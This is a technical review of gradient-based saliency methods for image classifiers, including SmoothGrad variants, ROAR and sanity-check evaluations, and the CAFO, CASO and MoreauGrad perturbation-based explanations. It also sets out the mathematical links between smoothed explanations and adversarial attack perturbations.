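With all pixels present, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food 101. Networks retrained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were almost as accurate. SmoothGrad did worse than random choice and the single raw gradient, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both. On ImageNet, they reduced accuracy to 11.1% and 10.4%, compared with 63.5% for random removal.

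However, this comparison is unfair to SmoothGrad, because the researchers ranked the unsquared maps by signed value. They therefore treated pixels with large negative derivatives as unimportant and removed them among the last. In the reverse test, the highest and lowest tenths of the ranking gave nearly the same accuracy, well above random, for both SmoothGrad and the raw gradient. We would expect this result if the most positive and most negative derivatives mark equally useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues themselves observe that a derivative's size may matter more than its sign.

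Squaring a single raw gradient, which ranks pixels by the size of their gradient regardless of sign, did only slightly better than random, so most of the improvement came from averaging the squares over noisy copies. The results table doesn't include SmoothGrad ranked by absolute value, a comparison that would show how much of SmoothGrad's failure comes from the signs.

They also note that the average gradient is small for many images, so SmoothGrad-Squared nearly equals VarGrad by the identity above. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore mainly evidence that the gradient's variability is a guide to important pixels, not that the signed average an attacker could use is one.

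### Objections to ROAR

ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible but not certain, because the original network might recognise a bird by its beak alone. A map that highlights the whole bird would then do very well in ROAR, since the retrained network could not use the wings or tail either, but the map would describe the original network poorly. Hooker and colleagues saw that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so this concern applies directly to the methods that did best.

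If accuracy does not drop, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. Testing several levels of removal helps tell these cases apart, because accuracy should fall abruptly once all the pixels carrying that information are gone.

A further problem, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues to the class. Such cues would raise accuracy, so they cannot explain the low accuracies under SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. But they might explain part of SmoothGrad's poor result, if its fine pattern of positive and negative derivatives differs from class to class.

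The meaning of "important" is also disputed. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the ROAR paper, noted that the goal of an importance estimate is unclear. ROAR tests which pixels carry information that a classifier can learn to use, whereas a gradient measures how the existing network's output responds to small changes. The raw gradient is by definition a correct measure of that response, so its poor ROAR result means only that it is a bad guide to which pixels to erase.

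Later evidence also favours squaring. Mehrpanah and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet images without retraining the model, while acknowledging the known problems with this approach. SmoothGrad's deletion score was 0.179 and SmoothGrad-Squared's was 0.157 (lower is better). But they too ranked the unsquared maps by signed values, so their comparison has the same weakness.

### Randomising the network

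A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing the weights with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input until the whole network was random. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

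When the network's weights were randomized, raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation's sharp pictures therefore could not have depended much on what the network had learned. This is direct evidence against judging maps by appearance, which is how the original SmoothGrad study judged them.

However, SmoothGrad's map comes to resemble a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen using a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds them up. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so the derivative is constant. At an edge,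 the pattern of active units changes, so the derivative changes too. The outline of an object can therefore appear in the map even when the filter is random.

Whether researchers compare signed or absolute maps also affects the result. For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, randomising the top layers quickly reduced the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps to zero, but the absolute maps still looked similar. Taking absolute values can therefore hide evidence that the network has changed.

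*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the weight test depend on the data. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A method may therefore fail the original test more because the task is easy, with edges and relevant pixels coinciding, than because the method is faulty.

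*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks with Integrated Gradients, alone and combined with SmoothGrad. Without the final multiplication by the input, both were sensitive to random weights. Their infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input, rose from about the second or third randomised layer. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth.

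Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. It shows that SmoothGrad depends on the trained network, but not that it describes the network correctly. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass, because new weights would produce a new picture.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the opposite requirement, that a map should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, reaching 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images by adjusting the constants in the first layer. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b and the input becomes x + m, replacing b by b − w·m restores the original result. The second network therefore has the same output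 and gradients on each shifted image as the first has on the original.

SmoothGrad therefore gave identical maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and SmoothHess would also give identical results, since they use the same gradients at the same noisy copies. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's behavior here depends on the method it averages. When they applied it to the gradient multiplied by the input, the maps differed. For a pixel with value 0.5 and derivative 2, for example, the product changes from 1 to −1.

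One can reply that multiplying by the input measures a feature's contribution relative to zero. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps measure contributions relative to different colours. Integrated Gradients also depends on the reference point. Its maps agreed when the baseline was a black image in both encodings, but not when it was a vector of zeros. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which removes the problem for this kind of shift but not for every transformation. They also showed that a suitable shift can put misleading shapes into some maps.

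The raw gradient passes this test too, so it cannot show whether averaging makes a map more faithful.

### Stability against fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, examined how the map depends on which images the network was trained on. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test images. As σ increased, the two networks' maps became more alike, but each moved further from its own network's raw gradient. Ye and Farnia call closeness to the raw gradient "fidelity".

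They also measured how much the 500 highest-ranked pixels of two networks overlapped, using 100 samples and noise of 15% of the pixel range. The score is the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appear in either set.

| Difference between the two networks | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training procedure | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
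| ResNet-50 and Swin-T (a transformer) | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most of these comparisons, but the overlap remained low. A score of 0.122 means about 109 of the 500 pixels are shared.

Their upper bound on instability shrinks as σ grows, in proportion to σ raised to the power −1/(1 + βc), where β measures the smoothness of the training loss and c sets the size of the training steps. They also bound the loss of fidelity by a constant times σ√m, where m is the number of features. The second bound needs smooth activation functions. For a ReLU unit at x = −0.001, the raw gradient is 0, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives about 0.46. Moving x closer to the kink gives almost the same gap at smaller noise levels, so the worst-case difference does not shrink with σ.

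Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for debugging a particular network and more for learning about the phenomenon behind the data. This advice is sensible if the raw gradient is the right standard, which it is only for very small changes to the input. In the SmoothHess experiments, SmoothGrad predicted the network's output within a set distance of the input better than the raw gradient did, so a smoothed gradient that differs more from the raw gradient does not always describe the network less well. Agreement between networks is also not always desirable, since two networks may really use different pixels.

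### Rankings that reverse with the noise level

Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed that changing σ can reverse the order in which SmoothGrad-Squared ranks two features. This happens for f = x₁ + x₂² at the origin. The derivatives at a noisy copy are 1 and 2δ₂, so SmoothGrad-Squared gives (1, 4σ²), which ranks x₂ above x₁ only when σ > 1/2.

| Noise level σ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
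| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

The ranking reverses at σ = 0.5.

Their proof does not establish this. It relies on a formula in which noise suppresses high frequencies in the squared gradient, as it does in SmoothGrad. They derive the formula by treating the average of the squared gradient as if it were the total of a squared, blurred gradient. These differ because blurring first lets positive and negative values cancel. For example, with σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad-Squared still gives the ripple 0.1·sin(20x₁) a value of 2.0.

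They describe the reversal as a contradiction and propose averaging SmoothGrad-Squared over many noise levels, a method they call SpectralLens. The researcher then has to choose a range of σ instead of a single value. In the example, averaging over σ from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1.33), while averaging from 0 to 0.5 gives (1, 0.33), so the ranking can still reverse. The reversal may not be a contradiction, however. The function is steeper in x₁ near the origin and usually steeper in x₂ further away, so each ranking is correct for its own neighbourhood, provided that the researcher reports σ.

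Mehrpanah and colleagues also favour squares because the sign of an averaged gradient can change with the amount of perturbation. The same fact is a reason to keep the sign when choosing how to change the input, because the best direction can depend on the size of the step.

### The gap between a network and its smooth surrogate

In their 2025 study of complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how grainy a map is by its expected frequency. They break the map into spatial waves, multiply the squared strength of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. "Frequency" here refers to detail across the picture, not to how the score changes with pixel values. Grainier maps have higher expected frequencies. Their "explanation gap" compares the expected frequency for the original network with that for its smoothed surrogate.

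They argue that this is more principled than scoring maps by removing pixels, because removal scores depend on the replacement colour and the order of removal. They also found that training with smoother activation functions gives less grainy raw gradients, so there is less need to smooth them afterwards. As with adding noise during training, though, the cleaner explanation applies to a different network from the original.

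A large gap shows that smoothing has changed the map's overall level of detail. The two maps can still differ when the gap is small, because expected frequency ignores where the detail lies and what sign it has. For example, a map and its exact negative have the same expected frequency, so the gap between them is zero, but an attacker following one would move every pixel in the opposite direction from an attacker following the other.

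## Explanations defined as loss-raising perturbations

SmoothGrad and its variants combine gradients, and the result may or may not be a good attack direction. In 2019, Singla and colleagues instead defined a feature's importance as how much it changes in the small perturbation that raises the loss most.

### The importance problem and the attacker's problem

For an input x with label y, they look for the perturbation Δ that solves

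maximise J(x + Δ), subject to ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k and ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

where J is the loss for label y and ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of features that change. The saliency map shows the size of each entry of Δ, without its sign.

This definition can credit features that matter only in combination. Suppose the loss is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input is (0.4, 0.4) and ρ = 0.2. Changing one feature alone brings the sum to at most 1, so the loss stays at 0. Raising both by 0.14 brings the sum to 1.08 and the loss to 0.08.

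Without the limit on the number of features, this is the problem that PGD with an L2 budget is used to solve. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes an "elastic-net" attack that penalises both the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. The L1 penalty stands in for the limit. It is commonly used instead of counting changed features because it sets small changes to exactly zero and is much easier to optimise than a count. Singla and colleagues use the same two penalties in their practical methods, CAFO and CASO.

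| | Importance problem | CAFO and CASO | Elastic-net attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to change | Loss for label y | Taylor approximation of that loss at x | Gap between the target class's logit and the largest other logit |
| Size of perturbation | L2 length at most ρ | Squared L2 penalty | Squared L2 penalty |
| Number of features | At most k | L1 penalty | L1 penalty |
| Pixel range | No limit | No limit | 0 to 1 |
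| New prediction | Not required | Not required | Must be the target class |

CAFO and CASO do not restrict perturbed pixels to the valid range, so they can mark a black pixel as important because darkening it would raise the loss, even though an attacker could not darken it further. The elastic-net attack also recomputes the gradient after every step, whereas CAFO and CASO approximate the loss only once, at the original input.

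### CAFO: the gradient, with small entries removed

CAFO stands for Context-Aware First-Order. It replaces the loss with its linear approximation and solves

maximise g·Δ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖₂²

where g = ∇J(x) is the loss gradient. A larger λ₁ leaves fewer features in the map, and a larger λ₂ makes the perturbation smaller.

With λ₁ = 0, the derivative of the objective is g − 2λ₂Δ. Setting it to zero gives

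Δ = g / (2λ₂)

The paper's main text gives g/λ₂, which differs only in scale from the correct expression in the appendix. CAFO without the sparsity term is therefore the ordinary loss gradient, and rescaling it to length ε gives the one-step L2 attack.

With λ₁ above 0, each feature can still be solved separately. The best Δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, so feature i contributes (|gᵢ| − λ₁)|Δᵢ| − λ₂Δᵢ² to the objective. The maximum is at

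Δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ₁, 0) / (2λ₂)

This operation is called soft-thresholding. It sets every derivative smaller than λ₁ to zero and shrinks the others by λ₁.

CAFO accounts for context only through the choice of λ₁, because each entry otherwise depends only on that feature's own derivative. In the example above, the gradient at (0.4, 0.4) is zero, so CAFO assigns 0 to both features and misses the combination that the original definition finds.

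Singla and colleagues found that maps made with the L1 penalty looked less noisy than gradient maps clipped to the same sparsity. For CAFO, the formula implies that the two maps should differ little, since clipping the gradient at λ₁ would keep exactly the same entries. Soft-thresholding does make the weakest of those entries fainter, which may explain some of the cleaner look.

They also argue that, under a condition from compressed sensing, the L1 version has the same solution as the version that limits the number of features. This is not always true. In the two-feature classifier from the first section, the loss gradient at (1, 0.5) is (−0.81, 1.08). If λ₂ = 0.5 and only one feature may change, the best perturbation is (0, 1.08). The condition holds here, but limiting the L1 norm to 1.08 instead gives (−0.40, 0.67).

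The sparsity of the final map is partly the researchers' choice. For each image, they increase λ₁ until the map is all zeros, then keep the map with the highest loss among those with at least 75% zero pixels. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, object that making a gradient map sparse afterwards often makes it less faithful to the original gradient, and they change the training instead.

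Sparsity can come from the network itself. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on adversarial examples. An L-infinity attack with budget ε raises a linear function by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, so training against such attacks penalises that norm. They proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks, in the limit of many neurons, much data and a shrinking budget. In their experiments, adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm and made the gradients sparser.

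### CASO: adding the curvature of the loss

CASO, the Context-Aware Second-Order version, adds the Hessian term to the objective:

maximise g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖₂²

With λ₁ = 0, the solution is

Δ = (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹ g

provided that λ₂ is greater than L/2, where L is the largest eigenvalue of H. If λ₂ is smaller, the curvature term grows faster than the penalty and the objective has no maximum. An attack with a fixed budget does not have this problem, because the budget keeps the perturbation finite. Singla and colleagues set λ₂ to L/2 + 10.

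In the two-feature classifier, L/2 is about 2.46. With λ₂ = 5, the two methods give:

| λ₁ | CAFO | CASO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.081, 0.108) | (−0.159, 0.212) |
| 0.5 | (−0.031, 0.058) | (−0.068, 0.107) |
| 0.85 | (0, 0.023) | (−0.005, 0.035) |
| 1 | (0, 0.008) | (0, 0.011) |

Without the sparsity term, both vectors point along (−3, 4). At λ₁ = 0.85, CAFO drops x₁ but CASO keeps it, because raising x₂ makes the loss more sensitive to x₁. CASO can therefore capture interactions, but only those in the loss Hessian at x. In the crease example that Hessian is zero, so CASO misses the interaction, as CAFO does.

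### The Hessian of the loss

Near x, the logits of a ReLU network are a linear function of the input, Wᵀx + b, where column i of W is the gradient wᵢ of logit i. The formula for the Hessian, which the first section quoted, takes three steps to derive:

1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, g = W(p − y).
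2. Within a linear region, W and y are constant, so only p changes as the input moves. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to logit j is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. These are the entries of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ.
3. Applying the chain rule again gives H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

The label drops out in the second step, so the curvature is the same whichever class the loss is for.

This Hessian is positive semidefinite, which means that the loss never curves downwards in any direction. A short proof uses an observation in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), that diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a randomly drawn class. For any direction v, let sᵢ = wᵢ·v be the rate at which logit i changes along v. Then

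vᵀHv = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ)²

This is the variance of sᵢ when class i is drawn with probability pᵢ, so it cannot be negative. The loss is curved along v only if the logits of classes with nonzero probability change at different rates. Singla and colleagues proved non-negativity with Gershgorin's theorem, using the fact that each diagonal entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

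The formula also makes the Hessian practical for large images. With 1,000 classes, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is enough to compute its non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this took about 4.2 seconds on a single graphics card.

In research on attacks, the same matrix is called the Fisher information matrix of the input. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) move the input along the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction in which a small step changes the predicted probabilities most. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they choose the sign that raises the loss. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) finds this eigenvector from a small matrix with one row per class, much as in the calculation above.

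### Why curvature may not change the explanation

Singla and colleagues proved that when a classifier has many classes and is confident in its prediction, H is approximately a rank-one matrix along the gradient g, so nearly all the curvature is in that direction. Then Hg ≈ μg for some number μ, and the CASO solution without the sparsity term becomes g/(2λ₂ − μ), which points in the same direction as the CAFO solution.

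The proof assumes that the predicted class has a probability near 1 and every other class has the same small probability ε, with cε staying close to 0 as the number of classes c grows. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of about cε, c − 2 equal to ε, and one equal to 0. With 1,000 classes and a confidence of 0.9, the largest is 0.09 and the others are at most 0.0001. Multiplying the leading eigenvector by W gives a vector parallel to the gradient.

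An exact formula shows more clearly what the result depends on. Let p_y be the probability of class y and q = 1 − p_y the total probability of the other classes. Let w̄ be the average of the other classes' logit gradients, weighted by probability, and C their covariance matrix. Splitting the variance above into a part between class y and the rest and a part among the rest gives

g = q(w̄ − w_y)

H = (p_y/q) ggᵀ + qC

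The first term of H lies entirely along the gradient, so CASO and CAFO can differ in direction only because of C, which measures how much the other classes' logit gradients differ from one another.

With two classes there is only one other class, so C is zero and the explanations are exactly parallel at any confidence, as in the first row of the table above. Singla and colleagues listed the case of few classes as unresolved, and this result settles it for two classes. It does not hold when λ₁ is above 0, where the explanations in the table point in different directions.

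With more classes, high confidence is not enough to make C negligible. Substituting for g turns the first term into p_y q(w̄ − w_y)(w̄ − w_y)ᵀ, so both terms shrink in proportion to q. The theorem also requires the differences among the other classes to be spread thinly over many directions. This happens if many classes are equally likely and their logit gradients are unrelated. But if half of these classes have the gradient w̄ + b and half have w̄ − b, then C = bbᵀ however many classes there are. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about the logit gradients that its statement omits.

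Singla and colleagues also tested the rank-one approximation in a simulation, using a linear model with random weights. Its error fell quickly as they raised the number of classes from 10 to 1,000 or moved the confidence towards 1. But random weights satisfy the missing assumption, and the simulation again made all the other classes equally likely. A trained classifier given a picture of a dog may instead divide the remaining probability among a few similar breeds.

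### The test on ImageNet

To test the theory, Singla and colleagues computed both explanations for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50. They set λ₁ to 0 to isolate the effect of the Hessian, rescaled the two vectors to the same length and plotted the size of their difference against the classifier's confidence. The explanations were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed significantly when it was low. The pattern was similar for the same images with SE-ResNet-50, although the theorem does not strictly apply to that network because its sigmoid units make its logits curved.

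The theorem predicts this pattern, but the choice of λ₂ could also produce it. With λ₂ = L/2 + 10, the matrix that CASO inverts is (L + 20)I − H. As confidence approaches 1, H and L shrink towards zero and this matrix approaches 20I, so CASO approaches g/20. The two explanations would agree for very confident predictions even if H were far from rank one. Measuring the angle between g and the Hessian's leading eigenvector would be a more direct test.

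The optimisation may also have made the explanations look more alike than they are. It started from Δ = 0, where the first step follows the gradient for both methods, and stopped after ten steps.

The exact formula helps explain the divergence at low confidence. As p_y falls, the part of H along the gradient becomes weaker relative to C. Singla and colleagues conjectured that CASO is more faithful to the network in these cases because it accounts for curvature. They did not test this, and they compared their maps with other methods' maps only by eye.

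Second-order explanations are still used for models that the theorem does not cover. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) combines Hessian-based scores with two other measures to estimate how much each input token affects a language model's output. A language model chooses among many tokens, but its attention layers make the logits curved functions of the input, so its loss Hessian has terms that the closed-form formula omits.

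### Replacing the gradient with a smoothed one

CAFO and CASO use the gradient and Hessian at the input itself. Singla and colleagues defined smooth versions, which average the first- and second-order terms over noisy copies of the input before solving for Δ. They report using 50 copies with σ = 0.15, though a table in their appendix lists 32 copies.

Smooth CAFO replaces g with its average. Without the sparsity term, the explanation is the loss's SmoothGrad vector divided by 2λ₂. The sparsity term soft-thresholds the average, so a feature whose derivatives are large but cancel out disappears from the map. The resulting perturbation is the best one for a linear approximation of the smoothed loss but may not be the best for the loss at x.

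Torop and colleagues describe Smooth CASO without its penalties as equivalent to an attack on the loss that uses SmoothGrad and SmoothHess. But Smooth CASO averages the Hessians at the noisy copies, so for a ReLU network it leaves out the curvature at the kinks, which SmoothHess includes. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0 and the only other class has a logit of max(0, x). At x = 0 with σ = 0.15, the average second derivative of the loss is about 0.12, while the second derivative of the smoothed loss is about 1.45.

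*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) also treats the two quantities as equal when it analyses an attack that follows noise-averaged gradients, but they generally differ for ReLU networks.

Averaging also weakens the rank-one result, because each noisy copy contributes a term along its own gradient, and these gradients can point in different directions. If p_y/q were the same at every copy, these terms would sum to a multiple of the average of ggᵀ, which equals the outer product of the average gradient with itself plus the covariance of the gradients. The diagonal of that covariance is VarGrad. Smooth CASO can therefore point in a different direction from Smooth CAFO if the gradient varies enough between copies, even when the classifier is confident at every copy.

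### Optimising without a Taylor approximation

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, keep the idea of an optimal perturbation but apply it to the class score itself. For a score f, they find the point x* that minimises

f(x*) + ‖x* − x‖₂² / (2ρ)

where ρ is now a setting that allows larger perturbations as it increases. The explanation is (x − x*)/ρ, the perturbation reversed and rescaled. Where f is differentiable at x*, this equals ∇f(x*), so the explanation is the gradient at the perturbed input.

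For f = max(0, x) at x = 0.5 with ρ = 1, the best perturbation is −0.5, so MoreauGrad gives 0.5. The perturbation stops at the kink because moving further would not lower the score. The raw gradient is 1, and a linear approximation at x would give a perturbation of −1.

As with CASO, the penalty has to outweigh the curvature, or the solution may not be unique or change smoothly with the input. A ReLU network can have kinks that bend downwards, and no finite penalty outweighs these. Zhang and Farnia therefore offer a version that solves the penalised attack problem for the smoothed score, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input at every step. They prove that Gaussian smoothing limits the downward curvature to G/σ, where G is the score's maximum change per unit of distance.

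A sparse version uses an L1 penalty, which again leads to soft-thresholding. Both its definition and the published algorithm use (x* − x)/ρ, which has the opposite sign and so points in the direction that lowers the score.

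## When a smoothed explanation equals an attack's perturbation

CAFO, CASO and MoreauGrad are defined as perturbations. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, but negating it and rescaling it to length ε gives the perturbation of a simple attack on the smoothed function f_σ. Attackers usually want to fool the original network, and in that case the negated, rescaled SmoothGrad equals the attack's perturbation only in special cases.

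### The best single step under each norm

Suppose an attacker wants to lower a class score, and let g = ∇f_σ(x). By the smoothing identity, g is the limit that SmoothGrad approaches. A one-step attack treats f_σ as linear near x, so that a perturbation δ changes it by g·δ, and picks the δ within the budget ε that makes g·δ most negative. The answer depends on the norm:

- Under L2, g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is lowest when δ points directly against g and uses the whole budget, so δ = −ε g/‖g‖₂.
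- Under L-infinity, each feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do. Every feature moves the full distance against its own derivative, so δ = −ε sign(g), and only the signs of SmoothGrad survive.
- Under L1, each unit of budget spent on feature i lowers the score by |gᵢ|. The whole budget therefore goes to the feature with the largest entry in absolute value. If several features tie, any division among them works equally well.

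Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived one formula for every norm Lp. For lowering a score it reads

δᵢ = −ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The L1 and L-infinity answers are limits of this formula. However, their version of the L1 case leaves out the absolute value and the sign, so it would choose the wrong feature for a gradient of (3, −4). *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), gives an equivalent formula for PGD's steps, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) includes the sign in its L1 step.

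The table below lists the perturbations for g = (3, 4) and a budget of 0.1. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and −g, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Norm | Perturbation | Predicted fall in score | Cosine with −g |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.40 | 0.800 |
| L1.5 | (−0.044, −0.079) | 0.45 | 0.991 |
| L2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.50 | 1 |
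| L-infinity | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.70 | 0.990 |

Only the L2 norm produces the reversed SmoothGrad vector for every g, but attackers may have good reasons to use another norm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) compared values of p from 1 to 2 and found that 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly across the image.

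The two-feature example makes the L-infinity perturbation look closer to SmoothGrad than it usually is. In general, the cosine between g and sign(g) is

‖g‖₁ / (√m ‖g‖₂)

where m is the number of non-zero entries. It equals 1 only if these entries all have the same size, and it falls towards 1/√m if one of them dominates. For a large image whose gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, it is about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. The cosine for the L1 perturbation is ‖g‖∞/‖g‖₂, which for the same kind of gradient with 150,528 entries is only about 0.01.

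The L2 match follows directly from substituting the smoothing identity into the formula for the best step. It seems not to have been published as a theorem with its conditions, but several papers come close. Liu and colleagues suggested reversing the SmoothGrad map as a straightforward attack. Torop and colleagues defined their first-order attack as −ε times SmoothGrad divided by its L2 length. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and bounds the distance between their solutions. But a counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different prediction, so it already contains a perturbation, whereas SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

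### Conditions for an exact match

Reversing a SmoothGrad vector and rescaling it to length ε gives exactly the perturbation of an attack on f_σ if:

1. the explanation and the attack use the same class score;
2. they use the same noise distribution;
3. the attack has an L2 budget;
4. it takes one step, starting at x;
5. both use enough samples to reach the limit, or the same noise vectors;
6. the limits on pixel values do not restrict the perturbation;
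7. the explanation keeps its signs and is not capped or multiplied by the input.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For a linear function, for example, the noise level makes no difference.

### Averaging separates the scores

At a single point, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the loss all lie along one line. Their averages over noisy copies generally do not. With two classes, the reason is easy to see. Let m be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, and let p be the probability of the correct class. Then

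∇p = p(1 − p)∇m and ∇log p = (1 − p)∇m

SmoothGrad therefore averages the same margin gradients with different weights, depending on the score:

| Probability at the noisy copy | Weight for the margin | Weight for the probability | Weight for the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Noisy copies that the network confidently misclassifies barely affect the average gradient of the probability, but they affect the average gradient of the log-probability more than any other copies do. Such copies may be common at the usual noise levels, since Bykov and colleagues found that 10% to 20% noise moves inputs across the decision boundary.

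Suppose that half the noisy copies have p = 0.5 and a margin gradient of (1, 0), and the other half have p = 0.01 and a margin gradient of (0, 1). SmoothGrad gives (0.5, 0.5) for the margin, (0.125, 0.005) for the probability and (0.25, 0.495) for the log-probability. The two features have equal values in the first vector, feature 1 has the larger value in the second and feature 2 has the larger value in the third. The last two vectors are about 61 degrees apart (cosine 0.49), so an attacker who used the wrong one would be off by that angle. All three vectors would be parallel if the margin gradient had the same direction at every copy, as in a linear classifier with two classes. SmoothGrad applied to one class's logit can differ from all three, because it ignores the other class's logit.

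The loss raises a further choice, because an attacker can smooth it in two ways:

- The average loss, E[−log p], has the gradient −E[∇log p]. This is SmoothGrad for the log-probability, reversed.
- The loss of the average probability, −log E[p], has the gradient −E[∇p]/E[p]. This is SmoothGrad for the probability, reversed and rescaled.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, explain why the difference matters. They studied randomised smoothing, a defence that labels an input with the most common prediction among its noisy copies. An attacker must therefore fool a smoothed function. They attack a soft version of the classifier, which averages the probabilities, and argue that the attack should raise the loss of the average probability. Raising the average loss instead means looking for an adversarial example of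 the original network that still works after noise is added. They call the distinction crucial in practice and note that an earlier team had found attacks on the average loss ineffective.

In practice, Salman and colleagues replace E[p] with the average probability over a finite set of noisy copies and differentiate its negative logarithm. They point out that this gives a biased estimate of the gradient. The estimate still matches SmoothGrad, because for any number of copies it equals the SmoothGrad vector for the probability, computed from the same copies, negated and divided by the average probability. Rescaling to length ε removes the divisor.

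### Different noise and too few samples

An explanation and an attack that use different noise levels can point in quite different directions. For the function 0.1·sin(20x₁) + sin(x₂) at the origin, SmoothGrad is (1.21, 1.00) with σ = 0.05 and (0.0007, 0.98) with σ = 0.2. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.64.

AdaptGrad can still match an attack, even though its noise levels depend on the input. The attacker sets each feature's noise to the level AdaptGrad assigns for an image x and keeps it fixed as the image changes. The smoothing identity holds for any fixed Gaussian noise, so AdaptGrad's vector is the gradient at x of the function smoothed with that noise. The match can fail at the second step if the attacker recalculates the noise levels for the new image.

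Sampling causes mismatches even when the explanation and the attack have identical settings. Agarwal and colleagues use separate symbols for the expected SmoothGrad vector and its average over a finite sample. The expected vector is the same for everyone, but two finite averages agree exactly only if they use the same noise vectors. Let V be the sum of all the entries in the VarGrad map. The squared sampling error of an average over n copies is then V/n on average. If this error is spread over many features, it is nearly perpendicular to g. The cosine between the estimate and g is therefore about

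1/√(1 + V/(n‖g‖₂²))

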